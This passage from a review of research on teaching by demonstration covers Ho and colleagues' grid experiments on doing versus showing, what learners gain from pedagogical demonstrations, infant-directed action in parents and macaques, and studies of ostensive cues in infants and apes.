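As before, the larger model fitted the showing group far better than the plain planner did, with a test statistic that works out at about 32 per person. This time it also fitted the doing group significantly better (χ²(117) = 174.27, p < .0001), although those people had nobody to teach. Their statistic works out at about 4.5 per person, when about 3 would be expected by chance. This small excess is significant because the test adds it up over 39 people.

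Perhaps people who were doing the task tried some jumps out of curiosity, or misjudged the odds, and the belief-planning model's extra parameters fitted some of this behaviour. Whatever the reason, that model can fit better than the plain planner even when nobody is teaching, so the comparison between the two groups is better evidence than the fit within either one. Again, none of 10,000 random shuffles produced a difference between the groups as large as the real one. The fitted weight on teaching was also higher in the showing group.

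### Why these tasks favour showing

Informative detours carried little or no penalty in all three experiments. On the three-goal grid, the clearer route was as short as the alternative. On the coloured tiles, stepping onto a safe tile lost no points, so a demonstrator could loop repeatedly and lose only time. For this reason, a reviewer of the draft by Ho and colleagues objected to calling such routes suboptimal. In the jumper task, each extra step lost only 1 point, while the partner's answer was worth 50.

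Detours have worse consequences in many real demonstrations. A surgeon cannot make an extra cut to show a trainee where not to cut, and a baker who ruins a loaf to show what overproofed dough looks like cannot sell it. The planning model predicts that people will show less as the penalty for a detour grows, and at some point will only maximise their own score. These experiments did not vary the penalty, so they do not show where that point is.

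The tasks with coloured tiles and jumpers also gave demonstrators something general to teach. The partner had to know which colours were safe on a different grid, or which kind of jumper he was looking at. Ho and colleagues chose such tasks deliberately. If the learner only has to repeat the task on the same grid, the demonstrator can take the best route and let him copy it, so doing and showing would look the same. Someone walking a visitor to the station has no reason to take a detour, but she might take one to help him learn his way around the neighbourhood.

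The three-goal experiment is a partial exception, because people in the showing group chose different routes even though the partner only had to learn where the reward was. But they were mostly choosing between routes of the same length, so we can't tell from this experiment whether they would have taken a longer route to make a goal clearer when reaching it already showed the partner where the reward was.

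The instructions also made showing easier. Demonstrators knew that someone would watch, what that person needed to find out, and that their own pay depended on it. In the coloured-tile and jumper tasks, they had also just spent several rounds solving the learner's problem. By contrast, a parent tying her shoes may not have noticed that her child is watching, and probably doesn't remember which part of the knot she once found difficult.

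## Whether learners gain from being shown, and from knowing it

In the grid experiments, adults changed their routes when they had a partner to teach. To test whether these changes helped people learn, Ho and colleagues played recordings of both doing and showing to new people, and told only half of them that the demonstrator was trying to teach.

### Better demonstrations

For the coloured tiles, the researchers used all 464 recordings, eight from each of the 58 demonstrators. Each learner watched one recording, judged whether orange, purple and blue were safe or dangerous, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A learner's bonus started at 15 cents and rose or fell by 5 cents with each answer. Two people watched each recording under each instruction, for a total of 1,856 learners.

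Learners who watched demonstrations meant to teach had about 1.5 times the odds of a correct judgement (regression coefficient = 0.40, the natural log of the odds ratio; p < .001). Ho and colleagues plot the raw accuracies but do not give the exact figures.

Which colours were safe affected learners' chances of answering correctly more than whether the demonstrator was teaching. In Ho and colleagues' 2018 analysis, the log odds of a correct answer varied across the eight colour combinations with a standard deviation of 0.92, more than twice the effect of showing. They also varied among demonstrators given the same instructions, with a standard deviation of 0.33. If those differences between demonstrators follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person showing the task had about a four in five chance of being more informative than a randomly chosen person doing it.

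The gain was larger with the jumper tiles. Here 320 learners each watched all 16 rounds of one demonstrator, replaying them as often as they liked, and judged after each round whether the jumpers were strong or weak. Showing multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.5 (coefficient 0.90, p < .0001). Ho and colleagues print 2.31, which doesn't match their coefficient, but the discrepancy matters little. Starting from 70 per cent accuracy, 2.31 gives 84 per cent and 2.5 gives 85 per cent.

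Some of these learners may have guessed that the demonstrator was teaching, so part of the gain could come from how they interpreted her moves. An algorithm that always treats her as just doing the task removes this possibility. In 2016, Ho and colleagues gave people's routes across the coloured tiles to a standard algorithm of this kind, maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning. It starts with an estimate of how many points each colour is worth, calculates how likely someone just doing the task would be to make the recorded moves, and adjusts the estimate step by step to make those moves more likely. Its final estimates were closer to the true values when people were showing the task than when they were just doing it. Routes simulated with the showing model also led to closer estimates. The researchers present the difference in a chart and report no significance test.

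Showing may have come out ahead partly because the researchers did not let the algorithm assign a positive value to any colour. Without this limit, the algorithm might have inferred that someone who looped over orange tiles was collecting points there. The human learners were similarly protected from this mistake because they could only answer "safe" or "dangerous". Showing might help less, or even mislead, when learners can mistake a detour for something the demonstrator enjoyed.

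### Being told that someone is teaching

In the coloured-tile experiment, the informed learners read that their partner "is trying to show you which colors are safe and dangerous". Being told this multiplied their odds of a correct judgement by about 1.14 (coefficient 0.13), enough to raise accuracy from 70 to 73 per cent.

The evidence for this gain is fragile. The p-value works out to about .049 in the 2018 paper and .043 in the 2021 paper. Both papers report the same number of recordings and the same coefficients, so they almost certainly describe one experiment, not an experiment and its replication. Even if the true effect equals the estimate, a repeat with another 1,856 learners would have only about a 50 per cent chance of reaching significance.

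Still, there is good reason to expect some gain. Bohn and Frank, in *Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional Action*, describe listeners who assume that a speaker considered the alternatives and chose the most informative one. A learner who makes this assumption about a demonstrator can also learn from what the demonstrator leaves out. Suppose the blue tiles are out of the way. If blue is safe, people visit it 5 per cent of the time when doing the task and 80 per cent of the time when showing the task to a learner. If blue is dangerous, they never visit it. Two learners start from even odds and see the demonstrator stay off blue. The literal learner, who assumes the demonstrator is only doing the task, puts the probability that blue is dangerous at 51 per cent. The pragmatic learner, who assumes the demonstrator is showing the task, puts it at 83 per cent.

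If learners reasoned this way, rather than just watching more closely, the instruction should have helped mainly with recordings of showing. It multiplied the odds by about 1.19 for those recordings and by 1.09 for recordings of doing, but the difference was not significant (p = .52) and is too uncertain to rule out either explanation.

With the jumper tiles, being told made no detectable difference (coefficient −0.01, p = .90). Ho and colleagues suggest this is because there were only two possible answers instead of eight, and because the recordings of doing and showing differed so much in effectiveness that interpretation could add little.

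The number of possibilities could matter because a route can reveal a lot about orange and nothing about blue, leaving a pragmatic learner to interpret the lack of evidence about blue. The jumpers were all of one kind, so any jump was evidence about all of them. The simulations fit this account, because pragmatic interpretation made little difference to the simulated learners in the jumper task either. The number of answers learners could choose from doesn't explain the difference, since each question about a colour also had just two.

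The argument that learners had no room to improve is weaker. Showing raised the odds of a correct answer so much that learners who watched someone simply do the task must have made many mistakes. They had room to improve, though perhaps little to interpret, since the demonstrator wasn't trying to tell them anything. The argument therefore applies only to recordings of showing, where learners may already have been getting most answers right. But even learners whose answers can't improve can become more confident in them, and in the jumper task, being told did not raise confidence.

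Another possibility is that the uninformed learners worked out for themselves that someone was teaching them. *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication* describes earlier theories in which people recognise communication from cues such as eye contact or hearing their name, and from experience with the gesture. A marker on a grid can't make eye contact, but its movements can reveal that the demonstrator is teaching. The simulated learner that had to estimate whether each demonstrator was teaching separated showing from doing by 17 percentage points in the jumper task, compared with 9 on the coloured tiles. People also watched the same demonstrator for 16 rounds in the jumper task, but for only one on the coloured tiles. If uninformed learners gradually realised they were being taught, being told should help most in the first round. Further analysis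 of the existing answers could check this.

The two estimates may also differ only by chance, since two experiments with the same true effect would produce estimates at least this far apart about a quarter of the time. Averaging the two, with more weight on the more precise estimate, gives an odds ratio of about 1.09 for being told, which is not significantly different from 1. The table compares this ratio with the gains from better demonstrations. The ranges and the last column are calculated from the published coefficients.

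| Change | Odds ratio | 95 per cent range | Accuracy, starting from 70 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing instead of doing, coloured tiles | 1.5 | 1.2 to 1.9 | 78 |
| Showing instead of doing, jumpers | 2.5 | 1.7 to 3.5 | 85 |
| Being told, coloured tiles | 1.14 | 1.0 to 1.3 | 73 |
| Being told, jumpers | 0.99 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 70 |
| Being told, both experiments | 1.09 | 1.0 to 1.2 | 72 |

There is good evidence that adults gain from better demonstrations in these tasks. The gain is moderate on the coloured tiles and large with the jumpers. The extra gain from knowing that someone is teaching is small at best, and could be zero. These results may not apply to other learners or tasks. Ho and colleagues point to studies of infants and children in which cues such as "look, watch this" had a much larger effect.

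### Confidence without accuracy

Telling learners that the demonstrator was showing them the task had a clearer effect on confidence. On the coloured tiles, it raised their confidence by 3.57 points out of 100 (p < .0001), while watching a demonstrator who was showing rather than just doing the task raised it by 3.34 points (p < .001). These gains were similar, but showing improved accuracy about three times as much as being told did, measured in log odds.

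Some of these learners had a bad reason to be confident, because the person they were watching wasn't teaching. The estimates imply that the instruction still raised their confidence by about 3 points, while their odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of only 1.09. This doesn't prove that they were overconfident, because a rating of 80 on a slider may not mean an 80 per cent chance of being right, and they may have been too cautious to begin with. The rise in confidence was also small compared with the variation between learners, which had a standard deviation of about 14 points.

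A larger rise could cause trouble, as the blue tiles illustrate. When a demonstrator avoids them, a learner who believes the demonstrator is teaching is 83 per cent sure that blue is dangerous. If she was only doing the task, the correct figure is 51 per cent. Suppose the learner can bet that blue is dangerous, winning 1 point if he is right and losing 3 if he is wrong. He would take the bet, gaining about 0.3 points on average if she was teaching but losing about 0.9 if she wasn't. A literal learner would decline it in both cases.

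Learners in Ho and colleagues' experiments made no such bets. Each answer was worth the same amount however confident they were, so unjustified confidence had no consequences. Such confidence would matter if a pupil stopped practising because he thought he had understood, or if a machine wrongly treated a person's behaviour as teaching and acted without asking.

In the jumper task, showing greatly improved people's answers but did not detectably raise their confidence. Learners seem to have had little sense of how good their evidence was, which would make it hard for them to decide when to ask for another demonstration.

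### Machines as learners

Researchers can control exactly what a simulated learner assumes. In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022) paired a simulated robot demonstrator with a simulated robot learner. Each had an arm and three blocks, which it could arrange to reach any of 35 goals. A single arrangement could satisfy several goals at once. For example, if the red and green blocks are already together, moving the blue block next to the green one could mean "put blue by green" or "put blue by red". Moving the green block to the blue one avoids the ambiguity.

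The researchers trained one demonstrator only to reach the goals. They gave another an extra reward whenever its own method of inference could identify the goal from its movements. In situations chosen for their ambiguity, the first gave ambiguous demonstrations 64 per cent of the time, and the second 9 per cent.

They also trained two kinds of learner. The one they call pragmatic received a similar extra reward for movements from which it could infer its own goals. The name is misleading here, because this learner did not assume that anyone was teaching it and, as Caselles-Dupré and colleagues acknowledge, had no model of the demonstrator. "Self-testing" describes it better. The table shows the percentage of demonstrations from which each learner inferred the right goal.

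| Demonstrator and learner | 100 demonstrations per goal | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing, ordinary learner | 31 | 69 | 75 |
| Doing, self-testing learner | 61 | 76 | 76 |
| Showing, ordinary learner | 50 | 79 | 80 |
| Showing, self-testing learner | 69 | 82 | 85 |

With 100 demonstrations of each goal, an ordinary learner gained 19 percentage points when the demonstrator was showing the goal rather than only doing the task. With 1,000 demonstrations, it gained only 5. This makes sense, because a learner with plenty of examples can resolve many ambiguities by comparing them. With 100 demonstrations, self-testing produced an even larger gain than showing, but that gain came from practice at inferring goals. It was larger when the demonstrator was only doing the task, so it is not evidence that learners benefit from knowing they are being taught.

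Yu, Kaushik and Thompson (2026), in *Representing expertise accelerates learning from pedagogical interaction data*, came closer to testing whether learners benefit from information about the demonstrator. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on routes across grids where some cells carried a large penalty. Some routes came from an expert who avoided these cells. Others began with a novice who knew the goal but not the penalties, and an expert took over after the novice had spent two moves in a row in penalised cells.

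Networks trained on the corrected routes could often reach the goal after starting in a penalised cell, while networks trained only on expert routes could not, because the expert never entered those cells. But when the most direct route crossed penalised cells, the networks trained on corrected routes failed to avoid them, apparently because they had learned the novice's mistakes along with the expert's corrections.

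Labelling each move as the novice's or the expert's largely overcame this problem. In one set of 100,000 routes, only 500 came from an expert acting alone. Networks trained on the labelled version and prompted with the expert label found the best route about 30 per cent of the time, while networks trained without labels almost never did. However, networks trained only on labelled routes failed completely when the prompt left the label out.

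This is a much bigger gain than the adults got from being told that someone was teaching them, but the networks were given different information. Their labels distinguished good moves from bad ones. The people on the grid knew the rules and made few costly mistakes, so their learners had less need of such help. After taking over from the novice, Yu and colleagues' expert followed the best route to the goal, without choosing moves to be informative. The networks gained from knowing whose moves to copy, and a literal learner can use that information just as well.

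## Exaggerated action toward infants and other learners

In the grid experiments, the marker moved from tile to tile, so a demonstrator could teach only by choosing its route. Someone demonstrating with their hands can also change how they make each movement. A father showing a baby how to stack cups can lift each cup in a high arc, pause when it lands, then take the tower down and start again. Psychologists call this infant-directed action, or motionese. The second name comes from motherese, the slow, high-pitched and repetitive speech that adults use with babies.

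Infant-directed action involves several kinds of change. Some changes exaggerate the movement, altering its size, speed or pauses. Others are choices about what to do, such as repeating an action or showing one feature of a toy at a time. A parent can also hold the toy closer to the baby or show more enthusiasm for it without changing the action.

Ho and colleagues' model of showing explains demonstrators' choice of actions much better than it explains the other features of demonstrations to infants. It assumes that the learner sees every move and only has to interpret it, but a baby may not be watching. A parent must first get the baby's attention, and some of what she does may serve only that purpose.

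Studies of infant-directed action also make a different comparison from the one on the grid. They compare how parents show an object to a baby and to an adult, which measures how showing depends on the learner. Because parents are showing the object in both cases, the difference probably understates how much their actions differ from what they would do with nobody to teach.

### Rating mothers on video

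Brand, Baldwin and Ashburn (2002), in *Evidence for 'motionese'*, filmed 51 mothers demonstrating five novel objects. Some showed the objects to their own baby, aged 6 to 8 or 11 to 13 months, and the others to an adult they knew well, such as a spouse or close friend. Every mother received a description of two things each object could do, which kept the demonstrations roughly comparable.

Raters then scored the videos on eight dimensions. Przednowek (2009), in *Uncovering the Scope of Infant-Directed Action*, explains what each one covered.

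| Dimension | What the raters judged | Infants compared with adults |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | How near to the partner the mother held the object | Higher |
| Interactiveness | Eye contact, offering the object, handling it together | Higher |
| Enthusiasm | How much fun the mother made the object seem | Higher |
| Simplification | Single actions separated by pauses, as opposed to a complex series | Higher |
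| Repetitiveness | How often she repeated her actions | Higher |
| Range of motion | Broad movements as opposed to small ones | Higher |
| Rate | How fast she handled the object | Similar |
| Punctuation | Sharp movements with many pauses, as opposed to smooth ones | Similar |

The ratings don't show whether mothers paused more for infants, because pauses counted towards both simplification and punctuation, and only simplification differed between the two. The baby's age made no difference.

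Przednowek had 21 mothers and 21 fathers each show two objects to their own child, aged 11 to 13 months, and two others to an adult they were close to. One of the objects was a bumpy ball that parents could bounce on the table or put inside a clear hamster ball and roll. Every parent took part in both conditions, so a difference between conditions could not be due to one group happening to contain livelier people.

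With infants, mothers repeated themselves more, moved more broadly, came closer, and were more interactive and enthusiastic. Fathers changed only their speed, closeness and interactiveness. Przednowek found few differences when she compared mothers and fathers directly, so the shorter list for fathers is not good evidence that they modify their actions less. With 21 parents in each group, the same change can reach significance in one group and miss it in the other. Only closeness and interactiveness differed both for the mothers Brand and colleagues studied and for Przednowek's mothers and fathers, and neither is strictly an exaggeration of movement.

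### Measuring the movements

Raters watching a whole interaction can't easily focus on one feature at a time, and may miss a change that affects only some actions. In *Motion tracking of parents' infant- versus adult-directed actions reveals general and action-specific modulations*, van Schaik, Meyer and colleagues (2020) instead used motion-tracking cameras to record the position of parents' index fingers. Their final sample was 40 parents (37 mothers) with infants of about 14 months.

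The researchers made four cylinders that looked alike except for their colour. Each did one thing: the grey one rattled when shaken, the orange one made a sound when twisted, the red one lit up when pressed and the yellow one pulled apart. Parents learned from cards how the cylinders worked, then demonstrated all four to an adult, to their infant and to a second adult. One adult was the experimenter, who obviously knew the objects, and the other pretended never to have seen them.

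Van Schaik and colleagues found that closeness, repetition, and the time parents spent showing the effect all increased for infants, whichever object was used. Changes in the size and speed of movement depended on the object. The table gives these comparisons for the 31 parents with complete movement data, and shows how the infants did when they tried the objects.

| Object | Length of the finger's path, for infants | Speed, for infants | Average times shown to the infant | Average share of infants' attempts that worked |
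|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, shake | Longer | Slower | 2.2 | 64% |
| Orange, twist | No detectable difference | Slower | 4.1 | 10% |
| Red, press | Longer than for the experimenter only | Faster than for the experimenter only | 5.6 | 52% |
| Yellow, pull | No detectable difference | No detectable difference | 1.8 | 62% |

The general changes were also the largest. The average change in closeness was at least 1.3 times the standard deviation of that change across parents, by a calculation from the published statistics. For the rattle's longer path, the figure is about 0.6. (These figures are not comparable with the standardised differences on the grid, where different people did and showed the task.)

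van Schaik and colleagues suggest that parents slow down when the movement itself is what the infant has to learn. Shaking and twisting produce the sounds, so the infant needs to see how they go. The path a finger takes to the red cylinder hardly matters, and a quick, sweeping approach may help to draw the infant's eye to the light. This could also explain why Brand and colleagues' raters saw no overall difference in speed, since averaging over several objects would hide changes in opposite directions.

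Sacheli and colleagues write in their review that parents slowed down for a light and sped up for a rattle, which is the reverse of what this study measured. If they are describing this study, as the objects suggest, they reversed the result, and there is no need to suppose that a quick shake demonstrates rattling best.

Even exact measurements leave some doubt about whether parents exaggerate their movements for infants. The path is the total distance the finger travelled, so more shakes make a longer path even if each shake is of ordinary size. Parents also shook the rattle for longer when showing it to infants, so the longer path doesn't prove that any single shake was bigger. The researchers calculated speed by dividing distance by time and counted pauses of less than a second as part of the movement, so a parent who shook at her usual speed with brief stops would appear slow. With the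 red cylinder, parents held objects nearer to the infants, so the finger may have had further to go.

Much of the parents' repetition with infants was probably a response to failure. Parents were free to take an object back and demonstrate it again. They almost always showed an object to an adult just once, but the researchers had trained the adults, who got it right straight away. The infants often didn't, and one parent showed her infant the red cylinder 19 times. Parents repeated the orange and red cylinders most, and infants also found these the hardest.

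### Do infants learn more?

Infants prefer to watch infant-directed action. Przednowek describes an experiment by Brand and Shallcross (2008), who showed infants aged 6 to 8 months and 11 to 13 months a split screen with infant-directed action on one side and adult-directed action on the other. Both age groups looked longer at the infant-directed side. They still did when the researchers blurred the mothers' faces, so the hands and arms were enough to produce the preference.

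*How infant-directed actions enhance infants' attention, learning, and exploration* (Meyer, van Schaik and colleagues, 2022) summarises an experiment by Koterba and Iverson (2009), who told parents of infants aged 8 to 10 months how large to make their movements and whether to repeat them. Infants looked longer at movements that were large, repeated or both than at small movements made once.

Looking longer may be necessary for learning, but it does not show that a child has learned. The best evidence on learning is an experiment by Williamson and Brand (2014) with 2-year-olds, which Meyer and colleagues also describe. One group saw an experimenter demonstrate actions as people do for infants, another saw her demonstrate them as people do for adults, and a third saw no demonstration. Children in the first group performed more of the actions than children in either other group. However, the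 experimenter changed several things at once, including the size of her movements, her closeness and her emotional engagement, and any one of these might have caused the difference. She also adopted the style deliberately, so her demonstrations may differ from what parents do unprompted.

van Schaik and colleagues looked for learning from parents' natural demonstrations. They compared the demonstrations that came just before an infant's successful attempts with those that came just before failures. Neither the length nor the speed of the movement differed detectably. Successes with the orange cylinder followed longer displays of its effect, 4.5 seconds compared with 2.9, but there were few successes to go on.

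Across all four objects, demonstrations before successes were about 6 centimetres further from the infant than those before failures. This is odd, because parents move closer to infants than to adults. van Schaik and colleagues propose that there is a "just right" distance, close enough to engage the infant but far enough away to keep the whole movement in view. Demonstrations of the rattle did cover more distance when parents held it further away (r = −0.42 between closeness and path length).

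A simpler explanation is that parents leaned in when infants were struggling, and those infants went on to fail. The study also does not show that infants learn worse when a parent stays as far away as she would for an adult. That half of the idea is inferred from what parents do, and parents could be wrong. Most importantly, no infant saw only adult-style demonstrations, so the study cannot show whether infant-directed action as a whole helped. After a delay of several minutes, 16 of 36 infants worked the rattle at the first attempt and only 2 of 36 worked the orange cylinder, but there is no comparison group for either result.

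Meyer and colleagues replaced the parent with an animated figure to gain more control. Infants of about 15 months watched it put rings on a peg, stack cups and drop balls in a bucket. The figure always used normal-sized movements for one action, always used large movements for another, and switched unpredictably between the two for the third. The researchers measured frontal theta power, the strength of a slow brain rhythm over the front of the head, as a sign of attention.

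At the frontmost of three electrodes, theta power averaged 10.4 for the mixed movements, 8.5 for the normal ones and 7.8 for the large ones (p = .011). Large movements alone had no detectable effect. The differences were not significant at the other two electrodes, and only 23 of the 47 infants tested provided usable data.

To find out what set the mixed movements apart, Meyer and colleagues calculated how surprising each movement would be to an observer who keeps count of the earlier ones. After five large movements in a row, such an observer gives another large one a probability of 6/7, or 0.2 bits of surprise. After two large and two normal movements, the probability of a large one is 1/2, or 1 bit. In an analysis the researchers added afterwards, surprise predicted theta power slightly better than a measure of the sequence's complexity did.

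Afterwards the infants could try the actions themselves. When they were given only the right objects, 12 of 22 managed the action they had seen with mixed movements, 12 the one with large movements and 9 the one with normal movements. The mixed movements therefore raised one measure of attention but had no visible advantage over large ones in learning. Meyer and colleagues report that infants with higher theta power during mixed movements were more likely to succeed later, but the correlation they print is negative (r = −0.50). The way they coded the scores may explain the sign, but a cautious reader might put little weight on the link until this is clarified.

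Two other studies separate attention from learning, or the effects of movement from those of speech. In Rutkowska, Mermier and colleagues (2025), *Emotional Movement Kinematics Guide Twelve-Month-Olds' Visual, but Not Manual, Exploration*, infants watched actors carry toys in a positive or negative emotional manner. The manner affected which toy they looked at but not which they handled. Schreiner and colleagues (2020) found that mothers' infant-directed speech predicted how well infants learned an action, even after accounting for the mothers' infant-directed movements. Studies that measure only movement may therefore attribute some of the effect of speech to movement.

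### Attention or structure?

There are two main explanations of how infant-directed action might help infants learn. The attention account is that lively, large or surprising movements keep infants watching, and that infants who watch more learn more. The structure account is that the modifications show infants where one step ends and the next begins, and which result matters.

Evidence from exaggerated signing favours the attention account. Przednowek describes work by Masataka in which five deaf mothers signed more slowly, more repetitively and with bigger movements to their deaf 6-month-olds than to deaf adult friends. The infants looked longer at the infant-directed signing. Hearing infants who had never seen a sign language also looked longer at it, though they can't have been following the structure of the sentences.

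The structure account depends on infants being able to use boundaries between actions, and there is good evidence that they can. Baldwin and colleagues (2001), again in Przednowek's summary, familiarised infants of 10 to 11 months with a film of a woman picking up a towel and hanging it on a rack. The infants then saw versions in which the picture froze either just after she completed a step or in the middle of one. They looked longer when the freeze interrupted a step. Infants who had not seen the original film showed no such difference. The result supports the structure account but also weakens it, because these infants found the boundaries without exaggeration to guide them.

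Parents also adapt their demonstrations to the structure of the task. Brand, McGee and colleagues (2009), in *Repetition in infant-directed action depends on the goal structure of the object*, asked 39 mothers to demonstrate six objects to their infants. Three of the objects produced an interesting result only if the steps were done in a certain order, while the steps for the other three could be done in any order. Mothers were more likely to repeat a whole series of steps when the order mattered. Someone who only wanted to keep a baby's attention would have no reason to make this distinction. In an earlier cup-stacking study by Rohlfing and colleagues, summarised by van Schaik and colleagues, parents paused longer for infants than for adults once a cup had reached its final place, where a pause would help show the structure of the task.

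Each account may explain different modifications. Rohlfing and colleagues (2022) report that parents still pause for older children but use wide, rounded and long movements mainly with younger infants. Perhaps older children no longer need help to keep watching but still need help to find the steps. Surprise could serve both purposes. Meyer and colleagues measured theta power around the moment when the ring or cup reached its goal, and they suggest that an unexpected movement just beforehand raises attention when the result appears.

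Most of this evidence concerns what parents do or where infants look, and neither is enough to tell which account is right. A better test would be to teach infants a sequence of steps in two ways, with equally many pauses, equal enthusiasm and equally large movements. The pauses would come after each completed step in one version and halfway through each step in the other. If pauses work by renewing attention, infants should learn about equally well from both. If pauses mark structure, the first version should help more, particularly with the order of the steps. Researchers could also hold infants' attention with a lively voice while making plain, adult-style movements. If infants then learned as much as they do from infant-directed action, attention would be enough to explain the benefit.

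### When the learner is an adult

Adults also exaggerate their movements for other adults, as xylophone players did in a study by McEllin and colleagues, but it is harder to say when they do so. Van Schaik and colleagues detected no difference on any movement measure between parents' demonstrations to an adult who seemed new to the objects and their demonstrations to one who knew them.

An adult can twist a cylinder after seeing it done once, so parents had little reason to do more when demonstrating to adults. This result is therefore weak evidence against the idea that demonstrators adjust to what a learner knows. Van Schaik and colleagues suggest that adults might receive something like motionese if the actions were truly new to them, such as a complicated series of sports movements.

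People also adjust to the kind of learner they think they have. In a study by Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2009), cited by van Schaik and colleagues, adults had to communicate a hidden location without words. They made more adjustments when they believed the recipient was a child than when they believed it was an adult, although the supposed child and adult performed equally well. Observing parents with real babies can't isolate the effect of this belief, because babies also behave differently from adults.

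### Other families and other species

Gärdenfors writes that demonstration seems to exist in all human societies, but this could be true even if the exaggerated style varied a great deal between them. Nearly all the parents in Przednowek's study were white and most were middle-class, and the families in the motion-tracking and brain-activity studies lived in a mid-sized European city. We can't infer from these samples how parents elsewhere show things to infants.

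Other infant-directed behaviour does appear across several language groups. Przednowek cites studies that found motherese in speakers of Mandarin, English, Russian and Swedish, and one that found exaggerated facial expressions in both English- and Chinese-speaking mothers. It would not be surprising if people in these groups also exaggerated their hand movements. But parents can talk and smile at a baby in any household, while sitting across a table to demonstrate a toy may be less common across cultures.

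*Free-Ranging Macaque Mothers Exaggerate Tool-Using Behavior when Observed by Offspring* (2009) reports a similar pattern in one group of long-tailed macaques that floss their teeth with hair. Mothers paused more, reinserted the hair more often and flossed for longer in each bout when their infant was close by than when no other animal was near. Unlike the studies of human parents, this one includes a condition with no learner, so it comes closer to comparing showing with doing.

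The macaque mothers may have stopped and started again more often because they kept glancing at a nearby infant, not because they were teaching. Watching the same mothers near someone else's infant, or near their own infant while it slept, would help to distinguish distraction from demonstration. Whether the infants learned to floss any sooner is a separate question.

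## What children infer when they are being taught

Before a father shows his daughter how a music box works, he may catch her eye, say her name or tell her to look. Psychologists call these signals ostensive cues. They show a learner that the next action is meant for her, even if it looks the same as usual.

Csibra and Gergely (2009), in *Natural Pedagogy*, proposed that ostensive cues set off a special kind of learning in human infants. Their theory has three premises:

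1. Infants detect ostensive cues.
2. The cues make infants expect information that someone intends for them.
3. Infants take this information to be general. A baby who watches her father wind up a music box learns something about music boxes, not just about that one.

On this theory, an infant can respond to the cues without working out why the demonstrator chose a particular action. The pragmatic learner in Shafto and colleagues' model of teaching has to work this out, but doesn't need the cues if it has other reasons to think someone is teaching. The two accounts therefore make different predictions about a child who gets the cues from an adult who isn't teaching, and about a child who watches an adult teach somebody else.

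### Eye contact and other ways to get attention

Good evidence supports the first premise. Marno, Völter and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from communication versus observation in great apes*, cite studies in which infants responded to eye contact and infant-directed speech from birth, and others that found a similar sensitivity across cultures.

But a newborn may look at a face that is looking back at her simply because it is striking. The main rival to natural pedagogy is again an attention account, in which ostensive cues help only by making infants more attentive, as lively movements also do. In *Is ostension any more than attention?*, Szufnarowska and colleagues (2014) showed 6-month-olds an adult who turned to look at an object. The infants followed her gaze if she had first looked into their eyes or shivered while looking down, but not if she had merely looked down. Gredebäck, Astor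 and Fawcett (2018) tested 94 infants of the same age and also found that they followed gaze with or without communicative signals.

These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that infants need ostensive cues to follow someone's gaze. They provide less evidence about the second premise, because an infant can look where an adult is looking without expecting to learn anything there.

Pomiechowska and Csibra (2022), in *Nonverbal Action Interpretation Guides Novel Word Disambiguation in 12-Month-Olds*, measured what infants concluded as well as where they looked. In the first experiment, 16 infants saw two unfamiliar objects on a screen. A hand pointed at one of them while a voice said a made-up word such as "mize". When the voice then asked where the mize was, the infants looked longer at the object the hand had pointed to. In another experiment, the hand grasped the object instead,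 and infants did not connect it with the word. They made the connection only when an ostensive signal came before the grasp.

A grasping hand also draws attention to an object, so attention to the object cannot be the whole explanation. Attention can still explain the last result, because the signal may have made infants more alert before the grasp. Comparing the signal with something equally striking but not communicative, like the shiver, would test this.

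Marno and colleagues made such a comparison with 24 captive bonobos, chimpanzees and orangutans. The apes watched two people put different objects into a food dispenser. One person's object released food and the other's did nothing. A communicative demonstrator made eye contact, said "hello" and clapped before using the object. A non-communicative one looked only at the object, said "aha" and knocked it on the floor. The apes then chose an object to try.

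| Who communicated with the apes | Choices of the object that worked |
|---|---|
| Both demonstrators | 67% |
| Neither demonstrator | 65% |
| Only the demonstrator whose object failed | 45% |

Marno and colleagues conclude that the communicative cues led apes to expect something relevant, even from a method that failed. They argue that attention does not explain this, because they found no significant difference in how long the apes watched the actions themselves. However, the Bayes factors for these comparisons were close to 1, so the data provide almost no evidence that attention was equal. The apes also chose at about chance level instead of coming to prefer the object that failed, and we would expect the same result if the mixture of signals had confused them.

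Each ape made only two choices per condition, and all of them went through the conditions in the same order. If the result is replicated in a larger sample, it will count against the view that only humans respond to ostensive cues in this way.

### Turning on a lamp with the forehead

Much of the argument over the second premise concerns an unusual action: touching a light panel with the forehead to turn it on. *Imitation in Chinese Preschool Children* (Wang and Meltzoff, 2020) describes an early experiment by Meltzoff in which 14-month-olds saw an adult do this. Some of the infants later did the same, but none in the two control groups did so spontaneously.

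In *Rational imitation in preverbal infants*, Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002) showed infants an adult who turned on a light by touching it with her head, although using a hand would have been easier. When her hands were free, 69 per cent of infants copied the head touch, but only 21 per cent did when she was using her hands to hold a blanket around herself. The researchers thought this was because the blanket gave her a reason to use her head that did not apply to the infants, whose hands were free. Infants therefore seem to take into account why an adult didn't use the easier method.

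Király, Csibra and Gergely (2013) then varied the ostensive cues. Infants aged 14 months copied the head touch more often when the adult had communicated with them than when they happened to see her do it. Infants who were not given the cues tended to turn on the lamp without touching it with their heads.

A pragmatic learner would make the same distinction. Ho and colleagues explain such findings by the difference between literal and pragmatic interpretation. A literal learner sees someone who wants the light on and has chosen a clumsy way to do it, so the learner has no reason to copy her. A pragmatic learner assumes that the adult would have used her hand unless the head touch was part of the lesson.

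Other researchers have explained the original difference without assuming that infants reason about the adult's purpose. Paulus and colleagues (2011) pointed out that infants support themselves on their hands when they lower their heads, so they can more easily match an adult whose hands are on the table. Beisert and colleagues (2012) argued that the blanket distracted infants from the head touch. Both proposals concern the adult's hands, so neither explains on its own why ostensive cues made a difference in the 2013 study. Beisert and colleagues' account might be extended to do so, since an infant may watch an adult's method more closely if the adult has just spoken to her.

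Marno and colleagues describe an experiment with 18-month-olds that is harder to explain by attention alone. The infants saw two adults operate an unfamiliar device in different ways. One made eye contact and used infant-directed speech. The other did neither, but got the device to work more often. Infants tended to copy the communicative adult. If her cues had only made them watch more closely, they should also have noticed that her method often failed.

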